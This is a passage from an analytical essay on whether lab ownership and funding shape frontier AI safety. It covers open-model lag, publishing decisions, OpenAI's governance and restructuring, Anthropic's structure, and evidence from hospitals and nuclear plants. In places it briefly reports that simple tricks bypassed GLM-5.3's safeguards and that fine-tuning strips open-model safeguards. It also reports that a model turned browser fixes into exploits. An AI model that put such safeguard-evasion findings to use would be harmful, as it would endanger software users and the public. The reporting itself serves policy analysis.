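| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release, 177 days by 3 December |
| Epoch AI | General | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

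These figures probably understate the lead. Raschka points out that closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released. Models may also do better on tests whose questions their developers can see in advance. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

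Labs that quickly catch up with the leaders may have learned from published papers, trained their models on the leading models' answers, hired the leaders' staff or had the same ideas independently, so a short lag doesn't prove copying. But OpenAI and the other leading closed labs now reveal little about how they build their best models, and rivals still catch up within months, so a donor-funded lab's papers can't be the main cause.

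A lead over rivals can help defenders. Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected partners, who used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software before attackers had anything similar. About five months later, researchers at Anthropic concluded that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had comparable skills. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attacks, while the same tricks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had a commercial reason to publicize these results. Still, by its account, a careful lab that kept its weights secret had about five months before a much less careful one caught up.

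A careful lab could lose roughly those five months by publishing. In the earlier example, a lab's three months of tests prevent $400 million of expected harm. If an untested copy would do $100 million of harm a month until defences were ready on a fixed date, publishing would cancel that benefit by bringing the copy forward four months.

If the lab publishes its methods on the day it releases the model, it can bring the copy forward by at most the existing lag. With a lag of 64 days, publishing would do at most about $210 million of harm, a little over half the benefit of the tests. With the six-month lag in hacking skills, it could do $600 million of harm and leave the world worse off than if the lab had skipped the tests and kept its methods secret. Publishing during testing could do more harm still, because a rival might release an untested version first.

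The dollar figures are invented, but the comparison suggests that a careful lab should be most cautious about publishing methods that give a model dangerous skills, especially when it has a long lead. It has much less to lose by publishing things its rivals will work out in a few weeks.

### Do owners decide how open a lab is?

There are good reasons to expect nonprofits to publish more. Bostrom observed that universities depend less than companies on profits from exclusive ideas and have a stronger culture of openness. A nonprofit lab also has no shareholders to lose money when a rival uses its work.

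Yet companies have published much of the research that their rivals depend on. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI built its GPT models on that design. The open models in Raschka's comparison also come from companies, including Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Amazon.

Bostrom had explained that a company might give away one product to sell another, as software firms do when they offer a free program and charge for support. Moonshot's prices fit this explanation. According to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot sold the model through its own service before releasing the weights, at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot also charged double for a version that ran two to three times faster. Anyone with enough hardware can now run the model without paying Moonshot,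 but few customers have that hardware. Companies also publish to attract talented researchers, who want their peers to see their work. Sutskever gave the same reason for openness at a nonprofit.

Ownership may have more effect on how completely a lab publishes. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data. A company can give away a finished model and still keep the knowledge it needs to build the next one. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code. The nonprofits Ai2 and EleutherAI have published their training data and code too. Mozilla campaigns for this kind of openness, but it is easy to check what each group has released. A full recipe helps a rival more than weights alone, but these groups' models are well behind the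 frontier, so the leading companies have less to learn from them.

A donor-funded lab doesn't have to publish its methods, because the nondistribution constraint applies only to its money. OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4 while a nonprofit controlled it. Donors can push a lab towards openness, as Musk said he had done with OpenAI. But donors who worry about a race could equally ask a lab to publish its safety research and withhold its most powerful methods.

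Some labs already divide their work this way. In *Hello World*, the first post on its blog about alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), OpenAI promises to publish early sketches and notes that it would not otherwise release, so that others can criticise them. It still keeps the details of its best models secret.

### Can outsiders make an open model safer?

Supporters of openness reply that outsiders find faults that a lab's own staff miss. Bostrom thought this might be especially true of safety. A team that overestimates its model's capabilities will soon see it fail, but a team that overestimates the model's safety may get no warning until something goes badly wrong. Outside researchers may also spend more of their time on safety than the lab would, because they have less to gain from making its model more capable.

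He added that the argument may reverse for an exceptionally altruistic lab. If its staff care more about safety than the outsiders who would join, opening the project could dilute its efforts. So the better a donor-funded lab is at attracting careful people, the less this kind of openness helps it.

Outsiders have found faults in open models. Besides Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, the nonprofit SaferAI tested the earlier GLM-5.2 on tasks involving hacking and potentially dangerous biology. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of them.

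Finding a fault is useful only if someone can fix it. If a tester discovers that a closed model gives instructions for an attack, the lab can change the model for every user at once. A lab that has published the weights can release a better version, but it can't recall the old one. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that users can remove an open model's safeguards by training it a little further, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident. They recommend that labs release weights only after showing that they can control the risks. They admit that no common standard exists, so one company may publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release.

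A lab can also get outside criticism without publishing its weights, as OpenAI did when it let METR study the Hugging Face break-in. But the lab then chooses who may look and can limit what they publish, whereas anyone may examine an open model without asking. Anthropic's researchers, for example, could report on a competitor's safeguards without its cooperation.

Even publishing a security fix can help attackers, because it shows them where the weakness is and they can exploit it in software that hasn't been updated. The makers of the web browser Firefox publish the code for some security fixes before users receive the update. In October 2026, Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. An AI lab that published a flaw in a common safety method would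 create the same danger for every lab that hadn't yet fixed it.

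## What happened when safety-minded labs needed investors' money?

A donor-funded lab that keeps its most dangerous methods secret still needs enough computing power to build a frontier model, and donors have never paid for that much. OpenAI's first backers, including Amazon's cloud business and the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, pledged $1 billion in 2015, according to the legal scholar Weiss in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*. From 2016 to 2020, OpenAI received $133 million in donations, which was about 13% of the pledge, or about $27 million a year. In December 2018, Musk emailed the other founders that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

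OpenAI decided to take investors' money without giving investors control. Its history since then is the best available test of whether a lab that starts out funded by donations can keep its promises once it needs far more money than donors will give.

### A company inside a charity

In March 2019, OpenAI set up a capped-profit company controlled by its nonprofit, whose board could order the company to do anything, including drop a product. In its terms, the company warned investors that it might never make a profit and advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

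Weiss doubts that a cap on profits makes investors think like donors. If it had, the new company would have changed little. Large technology companies often invest in AI startups to get early access to the technology or to gain a big customer, and a cap on what their shares can earn doesn't limit those benefits. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI by 2023. OpenAI spent much of the money on Microsoft's cloud computing service, Azure, and Microsoft built OpenAI's models into its own products. None of these benefits counted towards the cap. When the two companies renegotiated in October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

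Weiss also argues that a cap makes investors avoid financial risk. Suppose an investor who put in $10 million can receive at most $1 billion. The lab must choose between a plan that will certainly return 50 times the investor's money and a gamble with an even chance of returning 200 times or nothing. Without the cap, the certain plan is worth $500 million and the gamble is worth $1 billion on average. With the cap, both are worth $500 million, so an investor who dislikes risk will prefer the certain plan.

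A cap on investors' returns makes them less keen on gambles with large, uncertain payoffs. Weiss worries that the more careful plan may be the gamble, since a lab that spends heavily on safety gives up profit now for uncertain value later. It seems at least as likely that the less careful plan is the gamble, since racing to build AGI before anyone else also has an enormous and uncertain payoff.

### Why the board lost in November 2023

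On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They had the legal right, and no investor had a vote. By the following Tuesday night, they had agreed to take Altman back. The table compares each group's formal power with what it could offer or withhold.

| Group | Formal power over OpenAI | What it could offer or withhold |
|---|---|---|
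| The four directors | Could dismiss the chief executive and choose new directors | Little that the staff or Microsoft needed |
| Microsoft | No seat on the board and no vote | Computing power, and jobs for anyone who left |
| Employees | None | Their work |
| Investors led by Thrive Capital | None | Cash for employees' shares, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion |

Altman's dismissal put Thrive's pending purchase in doubt, which gave employees a financial reason to want him back. The following Monday, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI lab there and offered to hire their colleagues, so employees could threaten to resign without much fear of unemployment.

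The directors' last resort was to let the company collapse. One of them, Helen Toner, reportedly told executives that this could be consistent with OpenAI's mission. But many of the researchers would have taken their knowledge to Microsoft, which had shareholders and no nonprofit controlling it, so letting OpenAI collapse would probably have defeated the directors' purpose. Weiss thinks this problem is common. Directors who care only about the public may still give in to investors or founders if the alternative is to watch the company fail.

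The directors also weakened their own position. They gave the staff no example of the dishonesty they alleged and had no successor the staff would accept. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed the employees' letter three days later. Weiss warns that outside directors tend to know less about a startup than the people who run it, and Toner later said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

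The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI's new board, found that the old directors fired Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. If the finding is right, investors and staff did not overrule a decision about safety during these five days. They still prevented a board with complete legal control from replacing the chief executive, and a board that wanted to stop a major release might face the same resistance.

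The directors did win some concessions. Altman and Brockman stayed off the new board at first, one of the four directors kept his seat, and Altman agreed to the investigation. He rejoined the board in March 2024.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI said that it again needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors putting in such large sums wanted ordinary shares. It proposed turning the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation that would run its own business. The nonprofit would receive shares and spend its money on health care, education and science.

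Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by a former OpenAI employee and several lawyers who campaigned against the restructuring, points out that the plan would have given the nonprofit no more control than any other minority shareholder. The plan also didn't mention AI safety among the nonprofit's future causes.

In March 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. Glaeser and Shleifer's model predicts this sort of pressure, because the more profitable a business is, the more its founders give up by keeping it a nonprofit.

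The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have gone to court over OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control, because a charity's assets must stay in charitable use. In April 2025 a group of AI researchers, lawyers and economists, including three Nobel laureates, asked the attorneys general to stop the plan. In May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and months of negotiation over the details followed.

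The attorneys general had a much better bargaining position than the 2023 board. The board's only threat would have wrecked the company. The attorneys general could threaten a delay, which would have cost OpenAI up to $20 billion in promised investment but left its staff, computers and products in place. They also needed nothing from OpenAI, and Microsoft could not make them irrelevant by hiring the researchers. Donors had much less influence. Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion failed because he sued too late.

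OpenAI's managers may have had their own reason to keep the nonprofit in charge, since the power that lets a charity restrain a company can also protect the company's managers from other shareholders. Musk and other investors offered $97.4 billion for its assets in February 2025. A week later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights, which could help fend off an unwanted takeover.

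### What the settlement requires

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, after accepting 20 requirements from the attorneys general. The table, based mainly on Not For Private Gain's comparison, shows what changed.

| | 2019 to October 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since 28 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the company | The nonprofit, directly | The company's own board | The company's board, but the OpenAI Foundation appoints it and can halt releases |
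| When the mission outranks profit | Always | Never | In decisions about safety and security |
| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit | The company | The company, subject to the Foundation's powers over safety |
| What the nonprofit owns | Reportedly about 2%, and all profits above the cap | Shares reportedly worth about $30 billion | 26%, then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares |
| Limit on investors' returns | Yes | No | No |

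The Foundation's special class of shares lets it appoint every director of the company and remove any of them at any time. Other shareholders can also remove directors, but only by a two-thirds vote, and they can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The Foundation chooses the replacements. If the Foundation voted its 26% of the shares against a removal, the other shareholders would need about 90% of the remaining shares, which they could not reach without Microsoft.

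The attorneys general made OpenAI go further than the balancing that a PBC normally requires. On safety and security, its certificate of incorporation requires directors to consider only the mission and forbids them to consider shareholders' financial interests. For example, a director deciding whether to spend three more months testing a model's hacking skills must ignore the profit the delay would lose, even if it is $100 million. The ordinary balancing rule probably applies to decisions such as whether to lobby against a safety law, and Not For Private Gain calls it unfortunate that the stricter rule doesn't clearly cover them.

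The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, applies the stricter rule to new models. Its chair may not be a director of the company. The committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model falls below the risk thresholds in OpenAI's own policy. The settlement ties the details of the committee's powers to its earlier practice. OpenAI had described that practice in a September 2024 document, which was still unpublished when Not For Private Gain was written.

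The attorneys general can intervene if the committee lets commercial motives override safety. They have the right to meet senior executives every quarter. OpenAI must give them 21 days' notice of any transaction that would reduce the Foundation's rights, and must pay for any experts they hire to examine it.

They also required the company to adopt OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which includes an unusual promise to stop competing with and start helping any other project that shares OpenAI's values, cares about safety and comes close to building AGI first. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a lab that meant this would have an e close to 0 towards that rival, because it would hardly mind losing. But the promise isn't in the certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain thinks it would have to be there to bind the company legally.

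### Will the committee use its power?

Critics of the settlement worry most about who sits on the two boards. OpenAI lists 11 directors of the Foundation, including Altman, and at least nine appear to be directors of the company too. Not For Private Gain questions whether even careful people acting in good faith can always keep the two roles apart. If the shared directors come to think mainly as company directors, the Foundation's right to dismiss the company's board will amount to a right to dismiss themselves. The consumer group Public Citizen called the whole arrangement "impermissible" because it puts the nonprofit below the for-profit.

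Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who co-wrote Not For Private Gain's statement, gives the attorneys general more credit. On a November 2025 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said the outcome was clearly better than OpenAI's December 2024 plan. He found it harder to call it a great deal compared with the previous structure, and considered it a bad deal compared with what OpenAI should have been. He most regretted the change to Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, which had been due to end when OpenAI built AGI but now last until 2032 and cover AGI as well.

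The previous structure may have been weaker than it looked, because the nonprofit's complete control failed when its board tried to use it in 2023. A narrower power that a state attorney general will enforce could be worth more. Whitmer doubted that the committee would use that power. It had four part-time members and no permanent staff at the time, and he feared that they would lack the nerve to block a product worth billions of dollars.

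Shareholders may also be able to enforce the safety rule. Delaware law lets holders of 2% of a PBC's shares sue if its directors neglect their duty to balance its purpose against profit. Whitmer thought that writing the mission into OpenAI's certificate made such a suit more likely to succeed. In a company worth $1.25 trillion, 2% of the shares is worth $25 billion, but once a company is listed on a stock exchange, holding $2 million of shares is enough. Going public would put OpenAI under more pressure to make profits, but it would also allow many more people to sue over safety.

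Paul Christiano, one of the best-known researchers in AI safety, joined the committee in September 2026. He had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models before founding a nonprofit research group, and later worked at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He wanted labs to improve their safeguards, "including slowing development as necessary".

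Not For Private Gain had asked for a new director with this kind of expertise, and the attorneys general had required the Foundation to have a second director who was not on the company's board by late October 2026. Christiano may be that director, since his statement mentions only the nonprofit board. But he is only one member of the committee, and the Foundation's other recent recruits have different backgrounds. In July, OpenAI named two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to its boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*).

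### A charity with a fortune in one company

The OpenAI Foundation has nearly all its wealth in OpenAI, so it can't lose that investment as easily as most foundations, which spread their money across many, could lose one of theirs. Its $167 billion makes it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation, according to a New York Times report of 1 December 2026 quoted by Slashdot.

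The OpenAI Foundation can do a great deal of good with its shares. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025 and approved $1 billion in grants over the eight months to early December 2026. But the stake also makes delays more expensive for the charity. If a delay cost OpenAI $100 million, the Foundation would lose $26 million, more than half of what it gave away in 2025. The old nonprofit would have lost about $2 million, if it really owned about 2% of the company and profits stayed below the cap.

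This can affect even unselfish directors. One who cares about curing diseases might sincerely believe that an earlier release would pay for research that saves more lives than the tests would. The settlement requires directors to consider only the mission when they decide about safety, but OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and a director could easily persuade themselves that medical research serves it.

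The Foundation could weaken this motive by selling most of its ordinary shares, and it would keep its power to appoint the board, which comes from its special shares. But other shareholders could then remove a director more easily. If the Foundation owned 10% of the company instead of 26%, they would need 74% of the remaining shares instead of 90%.

The Foundation also has a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, or about 17% a year. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could make the Foundation favour speed over caution.

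For example, suppose a careful plan would certainly raise the share price eightfold, while a riskier one has an even chance of raising it twelvefold or threefold. The Foundation's original $130 billion stake would be worth $1.04 trillion under the careful plan, but only $975 billion on average under the riskier one. The warrant pays nothing after an eightfold rise. But if it would pay more than $130 billion after a twelvefold rise (about 2% of the company's value at that price), the riskier plan would make the Foundation more money on average. The warrant therefore makes the charity more interested in long shots, which the old profit cap had made less attractive to investors.

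Whether the warrant rewards speed depends on its exact terms. Not For Private Gain describes a tenfold rise "within 15 years", which could reward reaching the target early. According to OpenAI, the number of shares depends on the price at the end of the 15 years. If so, a three-month delay in 2026 would cost the Foundation little unless it permanently weakened the company, and the warrant would give the Foundation more reason to take big risks than to hurry.

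A public share price would make the cost of caution much easier to see. In September 2026, Altman said it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). By 1 December, OpenAI expected to go public in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Meanwhile, it was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors had shown less interest than it expected.

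If the Foundation still owned 26% of the company, its stake would be worth $39 billion less at the lower valuation, almost a thousand times its grants in 2025. The real difference is probably smaller, because OpenAI has issued new shares since the settlement. Even so, if halting a release lowered the company's value by 1%, the Foundation's stake could lose more than the Foundation has ever given away in a year.

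### Anthropic had investors from the start

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and set up a for-profit company with a public purpose, so they never had to persuade a charity to give up control. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's October 2026 filing, Mowshowitz (2026) counts $141 billion raised from investors, about a thousand times what donors gave OpenAI.

Investors got very little control in return. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) explains that Anthropic's seven founders belong to a holding company whose single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on most questions. Members of the public can buy shares with one vote each, but they cannot outvote the founders on those questions. Lichtenberg reports that the founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which will not reduce their voting power. They lose that power if fewer than three of them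 remain in the holding company for 90 days.

For now, Anthropic's caution depends mainly on its founders, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust has less power than its four seats on the board of seven suggest. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of those four seats was empty in early October 2026, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The three directors the trust had chosen could therefore lose a vote to the other three. Outsiders can't read the agreement that governs the trust. Mowshowitz writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

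That may make Anthropic's structure more stable than OpenAI's was in 2023, when the directors had the legal power but Altman had the loyalty of the staff and the support of Microsoft. Anthropic's founders run the company, know its technology and hold most of the ordinary votes, so a similar revolt is less likely. But the arrangement gives little protection if the founders become reckless. Trustees who tried to stop them might need to win over the employees and the companies that supply Anthropic's computing power, as OpenAI's board needed to.

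OpenAI now has stricter formal rules than Anthropic. Its directors must ignore profit when they make safety decisions, and a charity's committee can halt a release. Anthropic's directors may consider profit in safety decisions, and because the company isn't a charity, attorneys general have no special authority over it. But investors who want Anthropic to hurry have to persuade founders who have promised to give away most of their fortunes.

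### DeepMind and xAI

DeepMind's founders sought independence only after they had sold the company to Google in 2014. For years afterwards, they tried to obtain a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. The founders had little to bargain with, because Google owned DeepMind and had been covering losses of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Google could also argue that it was entitled to control what it had paid for.

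xAI's status as a benefit corporation was easier to abandon, because no trust or charity had a say in it. The company dropped the status in May 2024, the same month that it announced a $6 billion investment. The timing suggests that investors may have preferred an ordinary company, but Musk controlled xAI and could have had other reasons.

### Do only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier?

Some people conclude from cases like these that a lab must maximise profit to survive. They argue that frontier models cost more every year, and that investors will invest where they expect the highest return. A lab that gives up profit for safety will therefore raise less, fall behind, and lose its influence over how others build AI. On this view, donors who want a careful frontier lab are wasting their money.

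The argument is right that donors could not cover a leading lab's spending. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, put Anthropic's future leases of computing power and infrastructure at $417 billion. Even the OpenAI Foundation, the richest charity in America, could pay for only about a fifth of the $800 billion if it could sell everything it owned at the end of 2025 for its estimated value.

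Frontier labs need investors who hope for very large profits, but such investors have funded labs whose managers don't have to maximise profit. They gave Anthropic $141 billion even though its trust and its founders' votes limit investors' control, and they put billions of dollars into OpenAI while a nonprofit controlled it. Sutskever's new lab, Safe Superintelligence, says that its business model protects its work from short-term commercial pressure, and it had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. Investors seem much more willing to give up control of a promising lab than to accept a limit on their returns. OpenAI removed its cap to raise more money, and Anthropic never had one.

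Weiss thinks few startups could copy these structures. Founders and investors usually share control so that each can trust the other, and giving control to outsiders makes the company less attractive to both. A few elite startups can still do it because investors badly want to own part of them. A typical AI startup that tried might not raise enough money or hire enough good staff, which would be bad for the public if the startup was careful. Weiss thinks regulators should look at who has power in practice, including power that comes from supplying money, computers or expertise, rather than require such structures or treat them as proof of good behaviour.

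A lab's commitments to its suppliers can put pressure on it regardless of who owns it. If Anthropic's $417 billion of leases run for 15 years with equal annual payments, it would owe about $7 billion every three months, whether or not it had a new model to sell. Anthropic can afford a delay for now. Mowshowitz finds that it has $131 billion on hand and took in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of 2026. A nonprofit with the same leases would owe the same rent and would have to raise it from donors or customers while it finished its tests.

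## Do nonprofits cut fewer corners in other industries?

Only a handful of labs have built frontier AI models, so it is hard to separate the effect of ownership from the effects of their other differences. Nursing homes and hospitals offer a better test, because thousands of nonprofits and companies run them and public records show how many patients die. But studies of them mostly measure harm to customers. Power plants are a closer comparison to AI, because their accidents and pollution also hurt people who never bought the electricity. Few charities run power plants, though, so the best studies of harm to non-customers compare companies with governments, or companies under different pricing rules.

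### Nursing homes

In 2009 Comondore and colleagues published a review in the medical journal BMJ that combined 82 studies of nonprofit and for-profit nursing homes. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* summarises the results. Nonprofits had about 11% more or better-qualified staff and about 9% fewer pressure ulcers, which are sores caused by lying too long in one position. Nonprofits also broke fewer government standards and used physical restraints less, but those differences could have been due to chance. Every statistically significant measure of quality favoured the nonprofits in 40 of the studies and the for-profits in only three.

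These gaps are fairly small. The reviewers estimated that if nonprofits ran every nursing home in the United States, residents would have about 7,000 fewer pressure ulcers.

Price may explain some of the difference. *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes* (Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues, 2015) used official inspections of all 10,168 German nursing homes. For-profit homes did worse in five of six categories of quality, but they also charged about 10% less. A home that charges less and provides less care isn't necessarily cheating anyone.

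Studies like these also can't show what would happen if a particular home switched between for-profit and nonprofit ownership. Companies and charities may open homes in different towns and admit people with different illnesses. Researchers can adjust only for the differences that appear in the records.

### What happens when the owner changes?

A hospital that changes owner stays in the same town and usually in the same building, so researchers can compare it before and after the change. They also compare it with hospitals that kept their owners, to allow for anything that affected the whole industry. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the share of patients who died within a year rose from 10% to 13% after a hospital was sold, and from 10% to 12% at similar hospitals that weren't sold. The sale would then account for one percentage point of the three-point increase. Economists call this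 method difference-in-differences.

Comparing a hospital before and after a sale can still mislead, because owners often sell hospitals that are losing money, and care may already have been getting worse. The new owner may also attract sicker or healthier patients.

In *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?*, Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002) dealt with the first problem by checking death rates for several years before each change of ownership. They studied 73,503 hospital stays by older Americans between 1984 and 1995. In their sample, 133 hospitals switched from government or nonprofit ownership to for-profit, and 81 switched the other way.

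One to two years after a hospital became for-profit, its patients were 9 percentage points more likely to die within a year of admission than those admitted long before the switch. That is a very large increase, since about 27% of all patients in the study died within a year. Death rates had not been rising before the switch. In the main analysis, the increase disappeared from the third year, but it was still 5 points in an analysis that compared hospitals within the same area.

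The hospitals' profit margins rose after the switch, and their staff numbers were lowest when the death rate was highest. Picone and colleagues suggest that the new managers cut skilled staff to raise profits and relented when they saw the results. Deaths within 30 days rose less, and that increase could have been chance. This fits the idea that managers cut quality where outsiders are least likely to notice, because it is harder to blame a hospital for a death many months after the patient goes home.

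Any change of ownership could disrupt a hospital, but Picone and colleagues found no rise in deaths at hospitals that stopped being for-profit. The main weakness is that the 9-point increase is based on only about 200 hospital stays, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 17 points. The study also groups government hospitals with private nonprofits.

A larger and more recent study found no harm. Joynt, Orav and Jha compared 237 hospitals that became for-profit with 631 similar hospitals that did not, according to HealthDay's *Hospital Conversion to For-Profit Status Ups Financial Margins* (2014). The converted hospitals' finances improved, but their death rates and other quality measures did not differ from the comparison group's. Jha told the Harvard Gazette (2014) that focusing on for-profit or nonprofit status "is a distraction" for anyone who wants better hospital care.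 The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* notes that most of the earlier evidence came from the 1990s. The newer result is probably a better guide to hospitals today, but the older one shows that new owners can do serious harm before anyone stops them.

Budgets can matter as much as shareholders. *The Impact of Privatization* (Duggan, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) studied 258 American hospitals that governments handed over to private operators between 2000 and 2018. It estimates that by the end of the period the privatisations were causing about 920 additional deaths a year and saving local governments $694 million a year, or roughly $750,000 saved per additional death. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that a review of 13 studies from several rich countries also found that care usually got worse after privatisation.

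But Duggan and colleagues' estimate covers hospitals taken over by charities as well as by companies, so shareholders may not be to blame for all these deaths. An earlier version of their paper reports that the hospitals had been running losses of about 4% of revenue before the change, so any new owner without a subsidy would have had to save money or charge more. Duggan and colleagues found no difference in trends before the change, but they acknowledge that governments did not choose at random which hospitals to give up.

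### Some investors want profits faster than others

Private equity firms buy companies, often with a lot of borrowed money, and try to earn a high return within a few years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied what happened when these firms bought American nursing homes. The data covered about 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of them in 128 deals.

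After private equity firms bought them, the nursing homes took in healthier patients, so their death rates would have made them look safer than they were. To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues compared patients by how close they lived to a home owned by private equity. Patients tend to choose a nursing home near where they live, and how close they live to one owned by private equity has little to do with how ill they are. If patients who live near such homes die more often than similar patients who live near other homes, the care is the likely cause.

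By this method, going to a private equity home raised the chance of dying during the stay or in the next 90 days by 11%, compared with about 2% without the method. Nursing assistants, who do most of the daily work of washing, moving and feeding patients, provided 3% fewer hours of care, and the homes' interest payments more than tripled. Quality fell most in the homes with the largest debts.

Gupta and colleagues warn that private equity firms chose which nursing homes to buy, and that some patients may have benefited. All the homes were for-profit before and after the sale, so the study can't show whether nonprofits are safer. But it suggests that profit motives differ in strength. For an AI lab, it may matter a great deal how soon its investors want their money and how much it has borrowed, as well as whether it has investors at all.

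Most nonprofit hospitals also differ from a donor-funded lab because they rely on fees. Hansmann (1996), in *The Changing Roles of Public, Private, and Nonprofit Enterprise*, doubted that fee-funded nonprofits offer much better quality than companies that charge similar prices. He thought the nonprofit form made much more sense for charities that rely on donations, so the hospital studies might understate the benefit of nonprofit ownership at a donor-funded lab. But such a lab could spend all its donations on AI research and still skip its safety tests.

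### Nuclear plants

An accident at a nuclear plant can harm people for miles around, whether or not they buy its electricity. From the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power companies. Regulators had set the utilities' prices based on their costs, so a utility gained little by running a reactor more cheaply or for more days a year. The new owners sold electricity at market prices and kept the profit. Some policymakers feared that these companies would neglect safety to increase their profits.

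Neither the buyers nor the sellers in these sales were nonprofits. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) notes that the sellers were investor-owned utilities. The sales changed how much an owner gained from each dollar it saved. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, this is like raising d, the value of a saved dollar to the person in charge, which should lead to more cost-cutting and lower quality.

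Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found the opposite. Reactors that utilities sold had fewer fires than those they kept, and fewer of the unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction. Regulators took serious enforcement action against them less often, and their workers received less radiation. The sold reactors also ran more of the time. Hausman cites Davis and Wolfram's finding that the sales raised output by more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

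Hausman's explanation is that unsafe reactors lose money. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells its power for $50 per megawatt-hour, which brings in $1.2 million a day. If a fault closes it for 30 days, the owner loses $36 million in sales and saves very little, because most of a nuclear plant's costs continue during the closure. An owner who keeps the profits therefore has a strong reason to spend $5 million on maintenance to prevent the fault, while a utility that can pass its costs on to customers has less reason to do so.

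The improvement may not be real. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods of this research, and found a much smaller effect on unplanned emergency shutdowns. When they left out 2008 and 2009, they could no longer distinguish the effect from chance. Hausman published a reply the same year. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, their result doesn't suggest that a stronger profit motive made the reactors less safe.

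None of these studies can measure the risk of a meltdown, which is what people fear most. Meltdowns are so rare that researchers count small failures instead and assume that plants with fewer of them are also less likely to have a disaster. That assumption is weakest where the owner's interests differ most from the public's. A malfunction that closes the plant for a month costs the owner a lot of money, but the law limits what the owner would pay for a catastrophe, a version of the judgment-proof problem.

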